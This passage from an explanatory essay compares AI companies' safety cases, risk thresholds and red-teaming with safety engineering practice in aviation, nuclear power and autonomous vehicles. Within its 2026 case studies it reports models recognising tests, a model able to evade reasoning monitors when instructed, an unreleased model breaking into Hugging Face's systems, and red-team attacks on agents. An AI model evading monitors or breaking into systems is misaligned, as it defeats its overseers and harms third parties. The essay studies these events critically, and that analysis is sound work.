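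The hospital could ask a pharmacist to check every prescription. If she misses one mistake in 20, the rate falls to 0.6 in 100,000, which is within the limit. But this assumes she reads the original notes. If she relies on the same summary as the doctor, she will miss the same allergies, and the rate will stay close to 12. The revised case therefore needs evidence about what pharmacists on these wards read.

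The hospital would have to review the case again if the supplier changed the model or the hospital started using the tool in the children's wards. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The document can become very long for a complicated system, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation.

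### From nuclear power to AI

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed, sometimes after a disaster. A fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and regulations issued in 1992 required offshore operators to produce safety cases. The method suits regulators who set a goal and let each company choose how to meet it. An inspector can check a rule about sprinkler spacing with a tape measure, but if the rule is only that people must be able to escape a fire, the company has to argue that its design will let them.

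Two papers brought the term into AI research in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, described four kinds of argument a developer might make about an advanced model. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm. For very powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems it had reason to trust. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, set out what a safety case might contain and how companies and governments might use it.

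Feakins and colleagues report that, the same year, Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda and published sketches and templates for them. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, used these two papers to define the term. Many people in AI therefore learned what a safety case is from AI researchers, without reading the older engineering literature.

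### What the companies offer in 2026

Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a safety case as an "assessable argument" that severe risks from a model have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google requires one when a model reaches a critical capability level, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same requirement applies to high-risk uses inside the company. After release, Google may update the case when it learns of incidents, and it sends material changes back to the same body.

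As written, this is close to the engineering meaning, but the acceptable level is vague. Google will judge it from factors such as how well the safeguards work, how often similar incidents have happened, and what other companies' models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since a criminal can choose the least protected chatbot. But two companies with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other to conclude that its own model is acceptable. The framework also does not commit Google to publishing its safety cases, so outsiders may never be able to look for defeaters.

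Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain threshold, explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a practice version about models that had not reached that threshold. Anthropic called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company was claiming to have reached a level of risk fixed in advance, which it was not. This is the reverse of safety-washing, because the company avoided the more impressive term and explained why using it would have claimed too much.

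In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but wrote that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model anyway. Two weeks later, it rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The policy still calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risks are under control, but mainly as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, though it would require such an argument of itself if, for example, it had a clear lead with a highly capable model.

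Anthropic therefore promised less when it adopted the more modest name. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The company now says that this could leave the world less safe, because careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. That may be right, but it is an argument about competition, and a safety engineer would want it kept separate from the argument about the model.

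Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks more like a safety case than its name suggests. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment affecting their behavior everywhere. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, about its earlier models, experiments with training meant to produce bad behavior, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of them. Another of the eight claims is that its threat modeling is sufficient, meaning roughly that it has not overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. The report also has a section on limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. An engineer would call these limitations defeaters that the company has not fully answered.

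The conclusions can also be unfavorable to the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A company writing only to reassure people would probably not have raised the rating. But the change has no consequences under the policy. Outsiders have also found gaps in the reasoning. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think the February report's section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion.

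One disclosure in the August report shows why upkeep matters. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, during the gap. In the hospital, the equivalent would be discovering that one ward had never switched on the software that copies allergy lists. Reasoning on paper would not reveal this, so somebody has to check that the safeguards in the argument are running. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, but it should have found it much sooner.

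OpenAI presents safety cases as a goal rather than something it already has. Its September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

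### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think the AI research has taken the name and basic idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that, in most of the work they reviewed, the developer starts arguing that a model is safe to release only after finishing and testing it. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test engines, for instance by checking what happens when a bird hits one, but such a test is only one step in the argument.

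An AI developer makes comparable decisions early on, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Someone who writes a safety case after training can report these decisions but can't easily change them. Google's framework is partly open to this objection. The company applies some safeguards during training but doesn't require an acceptable safety case before developing a model further.

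Feakins and colleagues also found evidence attached directly to claims, with no argument connecting the two. In their example, a template for showing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is supported only by evidence. To infer that claim from a model's failure on hacking tests, a developer would have to argue that the testers tried hard enough, that the tasks resembled real attacks, and that criminals would not have better tools. The claim is also too strong, because no finite set of tests can show that a risk is zero. A safety case needs to show only that the risk is acceptably low.

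The AI cases also lack a proper hazard analysis. They tend to start from a few catastrophes or dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal because its developers specified it badly becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions. A safety engineer would record the problem in a hazard log from the start, estimate how likely and how serious the harm could be, and track what the team did about it. A developer may limit its safety case to catastrophes, but then it has shown nothing about smaller harms.

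These objections lead to an argument about why anyone would use safety cases in AI at all:

1. AI researchers justify the method by its record in other safety-critical industries.
2. Those industries earned that record with the full method, including hazard analysis and work throughout the system's life.
3. If the researchers leave those parts out, the record no longer supports what they are doing.

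This argument is persuasive, but it removes only one reason for writing AI safety cases. Writing down claims and the reasons for them might be useful even if no other industry had done it, because colleagues can then see which step they disagree with. But a developer can't leave out most of the method and still rely on its reputation. Feakins and colleagues suggest that, if nothing useful carries over from the older fields, researchers should describe their work in other terms.

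They also offer their own example. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this claim, it addresses two dangers: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, which shows how a safety case could cover a model's whole life. But the example sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and its evidence comes from published research rather than tests on one real system. It is also a sketch, though they present it as one.

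### A target to meet

Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned about the missing limit. In their view, a safety case shows that a system meets a target but does not set the target. If the company in Beedle's example had set its limit after the calculation, it could have accepted the estimated risk of one death in 8,000 years and declared the tank safe without the trip. Engineers can estimate a risk, but Khlaaf and Myers West think the public, through its representatives, should decide how much risk to accept.

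The Google DeepMind definition they criticized seemed to reverse the order. By February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had the order right, describing a safety case much as Google's current framework does. This answers the complaint about the definition but not the one about who chooses the target, because Google still decides what is acceptable, partly by looking at its competitors.

Khlaaf and Myers West find the same vagueness in claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", since nobody has said what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it must be. They note that people can also use claims, arguments and evidence to reason about things other than safety, and that engineers call this an assurance case. An AI company with a well-argued document but no safety target could call it an assurance case, though customers might not know how that differs from a safety case.

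Some AI researchers have the opposite worry, that safety cases encourage people to look only for evidence that a system is safe. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that companies should publish risk reports instead, because trying to make a case for safety distorts people's thinking. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that engineers dealt with confirmation bias long ago by adding defeaters. This only partly answers the worry, because adding defeaters does little if the people writing them want the product released quickly. The method works when someone has the time, the knowledge and a reason to find flaws.

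### How defenders reply

The simplest defense is that the work is openly preliminary. Anthropic, for example, called affirmative cases "uncharted territory". This is a good answer to the charge of safety-washing. It doesn't answer an engineer who says that a particular argument is too weak to support a release, because releasing a model is a real decision even when the paperwork is preliminary.

Defenders can also point out that some of the research covers development. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on release but wrote that developers could adapt their approach to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the system's whole life cycle, and a 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute covered steps before deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this work but consider it limited. They also object to a separate safety case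 for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's post goes further than most of the earlier work in one respect, since it would make continued training depend on the documents. Whether this changes anything depends on whether OpenAI ever stops a training run because a document is not good enough.

The hardest reply to dismiss is that nobody has an accepted method for some of the risks. Lee and colleagues explain what makes AI different:

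- Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after they have trained it.
- For many tasks there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. But nobody may ever have shown that those were safe.
- A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when the model changes, so it can't freeze the version it tested.

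Feakins and colleagues, who have doubts about quantitative methods here, agree that it is still unclear which hazards an AI safety case should cover. If no one knows how to estimate the chance that a model has hidden goals, it would be unfair to criticize a developer for not giving a reliable number.

The hospital can describe its wards and trace how an omitted allergy could harm a patient without understanding the inside of the model. It can also require by contract that the supplier not change the model without notice, and it can reopen its safety case after every update. These are ordinary engineering tasks, and the difficulty of understanding deep learning doesn't excuse a developer that skips them. For risks that nobody can estimate, the honest conclusion of a safety case might have to be that the developer has not shown the system to be safe.

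### Paper safety

Older industries have produced hollow safety cases too, so it would be unfair to compare the worst AI documents with the best ones from those industries. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

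The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, harshly criticised the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as filling in forms. BAE Systems had left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without telling its customer how many there were. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He thought that safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

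Feakins and colleagues also use the phrase "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what everyone already believes, and they warn that AI safety cases could do the same. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had many of the features that critics say are missing in AI, including a list of hazards, an established standard and an independent adviser. Its failure shows that an AI company could add all of these and still produce paper safety. The features may still be useful, since Haddon-Cave blamed the loss of the aircraft on people doing the analysis badly.

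One of Haddon-Cave's remedies was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove that a system was safe. The Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Anthropic chose a similar name, "risk report", for a different reason, but Greenblatt prefers risk reports for reasons similar to Haddon-Cave's. The new name may help a little, but it doesn't stop a team from copying last year's report without thinking.

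Autonomous vehicles are a closer comparison, because their makers also rely on machine learning and also had to describe their safety work before there were settled rules. In 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments. Its guidance listed twelve subjects, including the conditions in which a vehicle was meant to drive, how it detected objects and what it did when something failed. The assessments were voluntary and did not need the agency's approval. A company could meet the request with a brochure that described its sensors and test mileage but made no claim anyone could disprove.

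UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for autonomous products. A developer that follows it must write a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard includes long lists of things that a team might have forgotten. After release, the developer must also take measurements that can show whether an assumption in the case was wrong, and revise the case if one was.

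In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driving system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. A company could truthfully write in a self-assessment that its cars detect pedestrians, but in a safety case it would have to say which pedestrians, where, and why its tests covered them, so a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the gap. The board later recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

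UL 4600 does not specify how safe an autonomous vehicle has to be, so a developer could choose a lenient target and still write a safety case that follows the standard and shows quite convincingly that the vehicle meets that target.

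## Risk thresholds and AI safety levels

A developer that sets its own safety target can choose one it already meets. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set risk thresholds that a manufacturer cannot change. The leading AI companies publish thresholds too, but theirs are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or hold back the model.

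### How nuclear power and aviation set their limits

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, was one of the first to ask how much risk the public would accept from a new technology. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his recommendation that the upper bound for nuclear power be the risk people routinely accept in daily life, about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one in 10,000. His design target was 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. (The quotation converts 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.) In a country of 340 million people, the upper bound would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the design target 3.4.

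Starr worked partly from the risks people already accepted. In 1969, he estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. He also distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk of one event that harms many people. A thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people add the same amount to the average person's risk, but a society may fear the accident much more.

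Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, after years of public discussion. One is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal limits the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year.

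For airliners, the US rule is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably kill most or all of the people on board, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) translates "extremely improbable" into about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived the figure roughly as follows:

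- Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
- About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so a new design should have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours.
- An airliner might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each may occur no more than once in a billion hours.

The figure of 100 was a round guess, and nobody voted on it, so Khlaaf and Myers West's phrase "broad democratic deliberations" seems to slightly overstate how democratic the process was in aviation. But a manufacturer can't relax the limit when its new plane fails to meet it. The checking is less independent, because the FAA delegates much of the work to manufacturers' own employees. Investigators criticized this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

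### What a capability threshold leaves out

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and describes capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. British chemical safety law also uses thresholds to identify dangerous sites. A company that stores at least 200 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas must send the regulator a safety report, which has to show that the company has reduced the risk of an explosion far enough.

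A capability threshold is a sensible trigger of this kind, but it can't tell anyone whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model to plan an attack that would kill 5,000 people. The safeguards miss one attempt in ten, and one in 1,000 of the people who get help succeeds:

100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01 attacks a year, or one in 100 years

If the safeguards missed only one attempt in 1,000, there would be one attack every 10,000 years. In both of these invented cases, the model is equally capable and so has crossed the same capability threshold, but the average toll is 50 deaths a year with the weaker safeguards and half a death a year with the stronger ones. In a country of 340 million people, only the stronger safeguards would meet Starr's design target.

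### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

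In biology, for example, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

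These definitions are concrete enough for two testers to disagree about whether a model has met them. The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is much vaguer. OpenAI's staff must assess the remaining risk and set a target for how well each safeguard works, but the policy doesn't specify how low the risk has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that without a level of assurance the policy "isn't much of a commitment". A risk threshold needs both a severity of harm and a maximum acceptable probability, and OpenAI has defined only the severity.

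OpenAI's 2023 version was closer to safety-engineering practice because it graded models on the risk that remained after safeguards. The grades were low, medium, high and critical rather than probabilities, and OpenAI said it would release only models graded medium or below. Fortune (2025) reported the 2025 revision as a loosening because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. That is partly a misunderstanding, since "High" now describes the model before safeguards. But the new wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell when OpenAI has released a model that is too risky.

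OpenAI also allows itself to relax its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real limits, but OpenAI's requirements still depend partly on what its rivals do, whereas aviation's one-in-a-billion figure does not depend on how often a competitor's planes crash.

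### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Those range from level 1, for harmless microbes handled at an open bench, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, which requires a sealed laboratory and often full-body suits with their own air supply. Anthropic put a chess program at ASL-1 and its own models of the time at ASL-2, and reserved ASL-3 for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

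Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels quite closely on biosafety levels. A biosafety level is a set of precautions matched to a danger, and even a level 4 laboratory doesn't have to prove that a virus will escape less than once in a given number of years. The term "safety level" would mislead a reader who took it for something like a safety integrity level, which limits how often a safety function may fail. The main difference from biosafety is that Anthropic is in charge of its own levels, while government health agencies publish the biosafety levels and federal inspectors visit the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

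The February 2026 rewrite largely replaced this scheme. Anthropic now lists four capability thresholds and asks for a strong argument at each one, instead of prescribing a safety level as the old policy did. A model crosses the threshold for automated research, for example, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if models normally became nine times better in a year by its measure, doubling the speed would make them 81 times better in a year.

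According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, but it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its main reason was competition. Anthropic also had trouble telling whether a model had reached its AI research threshold, which makes it hard to promise to pause there. Ruling out that threshold required assessments that Anthropic called "more subjective than we would like".

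Critics focused on the dropped commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the main change as abandoning the commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first. The person who led the policy's rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The post adds that people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, "and Anthropic is responsible for that."

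This is an unusually frank admission. The old policy was not a lie, because it included the escape clause, but many readers relied on a firmer promise than Anthropic had made. The new policy is weaker but more accurately describes what Anthropic will do.

### Google's critical levels, and who decides

Google requires a safety case at its critical capability levels. In April 2026, it added tracked capability levels below them. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical, much as a tank's alarm sounds before its automatic shutoff operates. Google DeepMind (2025) also promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". This is closer to a risk threshold than anything in OpenAI's policy, because someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. But Google has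 not set the acceptable level in advance.

The companies differ less in who makes the decisions:

| | Sets the threshold | Judges whether it has been met | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (US) | The FAA | The FAA, partly through authorized employees of the manufacturer | The FAA, usually after public comment |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | A group of its own leaders advises; top management decides; a board committee oversees | OpenAI |
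| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review of some Risk Reports | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Google | An internal governance body | Google |

Anthropic has given outsiders a little more say. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of the policy that show most changes. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, one of which changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of the changes corrected wording that readers had found ambiguous. Thresholds in a new field have to be revised, but outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a change that suits the next model.

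### The GPT-6 Astra decision

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is a rare public test of whether a capability threshold changes what a company does. The main events were:

- 7 August: OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls.
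- 18 August: In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many Astra tasks were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- 1 September: OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
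- 3 September: OpenAI released the model, initially to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Some changes clearly followed from the threshold. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It had previously required monitoring only for certain training and tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It also moved Astra work into more isolated environments, which took engineers' time and delayed research.

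The causes of the longest pauses are less clear, and the threshold may have had less influence on them than an incident in July. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later linked a two-week pause in training to the break-in, and gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI did not halt all development, although its policy uses the word "halt". One can defend this, because the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced new controls on the same day as the finding. But on that reading, OpenAI can end a halt by writing its own standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still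 rewriting it on 18 August. In a single post, OpenAI described in general terms the safeguards that a Critical model needs and announced that Astra had them.

OpenAI does seem to have been cautious in judging the model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra attacked a widely used browser without expert guidance. After 29 hours it succeeded against a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had an attack that worked on the official release. But Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower level, and it chose the one that required more work. (The Critical label was also good publicity for the model's abilities.)

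The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but it measures only one layer of the safeguards. Another layer, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. OpenAI disclosed this prominently and released the model anyway. The decision may have been right, but without a stated limit on the remaining risk, nobody outside the company can tell what result would have been bad enough to stop the release.

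The threshold therefore made OpenAI's work on Astra slower, more expensive and probably safer. OpenAI's leadership still had to decide whether the finished product was safe enough, and did so using an internal report of which the public has only a summary.

Anthropic faced a similar question that month and announced that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Only one company slowed down, but there was no common limit against which to compare their risks.

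### Outside gradings

SaferAI, an outside group, graded the written policies (Stelling and colleagues), and even the best one earned only about a third of the marks. Every company scored poorly on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which fits the absence of risk thresholds in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more than written policies. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies, and eight independent experts used it to assign letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

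Anthropic scored highest in both gradings, but no company scored well. The gradings are not fully independent because both rely heavily on what companies publish, which also means that a secretive company may score worse than its practice deserves. Both predate Anthropic's rewrite and the Astra decision. Anthropic might now lose marks for the missing pause commitment and gain some for its Risk Reports.

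A high grade would not make a model safe, because a company could assign responsibilities clearly, publish everything and test its models often while still accepting a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

### Whether the probabilities would be invented

The companies' best defense is that they can't state a meaningful probability for something that has never happened. Any estimate for an AI-assisted pandemic would rest on guesses about how many people would try, how much the model would help, and how often they would fail anyway. A false number could be worse than none, because a company could claim a one-in-a-million risk and seem as rigorous as an aircraft manufacturer.

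Aviation partly supports this defense. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to meet more objectives as the possible consequences of failure get worse, but it attaches no failure rate to software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. So a graded list of precautions, like Anthropic's original ASLs, can be respectable engineering even without a probability. But aviation combines its list with outside approval and a numerical limit for the parts of the plane whose failure rates engineers can quantify.

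Nuclear engineers faced the same problem before any commercial reactor had suffered a major meltdown. In 1975, a government study combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to estimate that the chance of a core melting was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating its overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later, a small coolant leak that the operators misunderstood led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, so its analysis was useful even though its overall figure was unreliable.

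Researchers are now trying something similar for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from SaferAI, divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. The researchers asked experts how a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. They also asked language models acting as simulated experts similar questions. They ran many random simulations to combine the answers into a range of possible losses.

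These estimates depend on the quality of the opinions used to make them, and the simulated experts may all make the same mistakes. But cybercrime leaves records of attacks and losses, so researchers can check and correct some of the inputs. They have much less evidence to check when estimating the chance that a model escapes human control, and Carlucci and colleagues saw no sound way to calculate it.

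People can decide how much of a risk to accept even when the risk is hard to estimate. A legislature could decide that AI-assisted cyberattacks causing a billion dollars of damage should happen no more than once in 1,000 years, even if estimates for a particular model ranged from once in ten years to once in 10,000. The developer could not use such a wide estimate to show that the model met the limit, but could use it to find which assumption accounted for most of the range and test that next.

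## Red-teaming, benchmarks and independent assessment

After a developer sets a limit on risk, somebody still has to test whether the model stays within it. AI companies rely mainly on red-teaming and benchmarks for this. The results are more useful if the testers know what would count as a failure and are free to report one.

### Red teams and stress tests

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises in which one side played the Soviet forces. In security, as Khlaaf and Myers West explain, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. A team hired by a bank might follow an employee through a locked door and copy customer files. The bank learns whether the guard challenged the stranger, how long it took anyone to notice the copying, and whether the lock was adequate.

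In AI, red-teaming usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to improve its safeguards. This can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not whether the company would notice a customer getting the same answers.

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers probably had in mind what safety engineers call boundary testing or stress testing. These tests use extreme or unusual inputs to look for unknown ways of failing. Suppose the trip on Beedle's tank must open the vent at 10 bar. An engineer would check that the vent stays shut at 9.9 bar and opens at 10.1, and might then raise the pressure faster than the pump could. She knows beforehand which results are failures, because the trip has a written requirement. Someone probing a general chatbot often has to read the answer and then decide whether it was harmful.

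### What probing can and can't show

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI red-teaming ignores the context in which harm would occur, and so can't show that a system meets a safety requirement. For instance, a tester who doesn't know which product will use the model can't say whether an answer about fatal drug doses is a failure.

Even when the use is stated, a clean result is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support the hospital's limit of one wrong prescription in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 cases with no failures.

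Even that calculation requires cases that represent normal use, but red-teamers deliberately choose unusual ones. If they fail to break a model in a week, the model may be robust, or the red-teamers may have lacked skill or time.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because a single success disproves the claim that a safeguard always works. This is why GAO's small test of four chatbots was informative.

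Defenders of red-teaming can also reply that it finds faults no analysis predicted. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. A hazard analyst would probably not have listed that fault in advance. Similarly, METR (2026) reported that a red-team exercise on Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents had found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's Sabotage Risk Report.

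This reply is right and compatible with the objection. A developer can use red-teaming to find hazards, add them to its hazard log, and then test whether the system meets specific requirements based on them. The mistake is to skip the later steps and present the red-teaming itself as proof of safety.

Some newer work comes closer to testing a requirement. In a 2025 competition organized by the security company Gray Swan, participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic deployment scenarios, with policies stating what the agents must not do. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. That is about 3%, but nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts. The policies made clear what counted as a failure, but the results don't show how often customers would encounter one.

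### How companies report red-teaming

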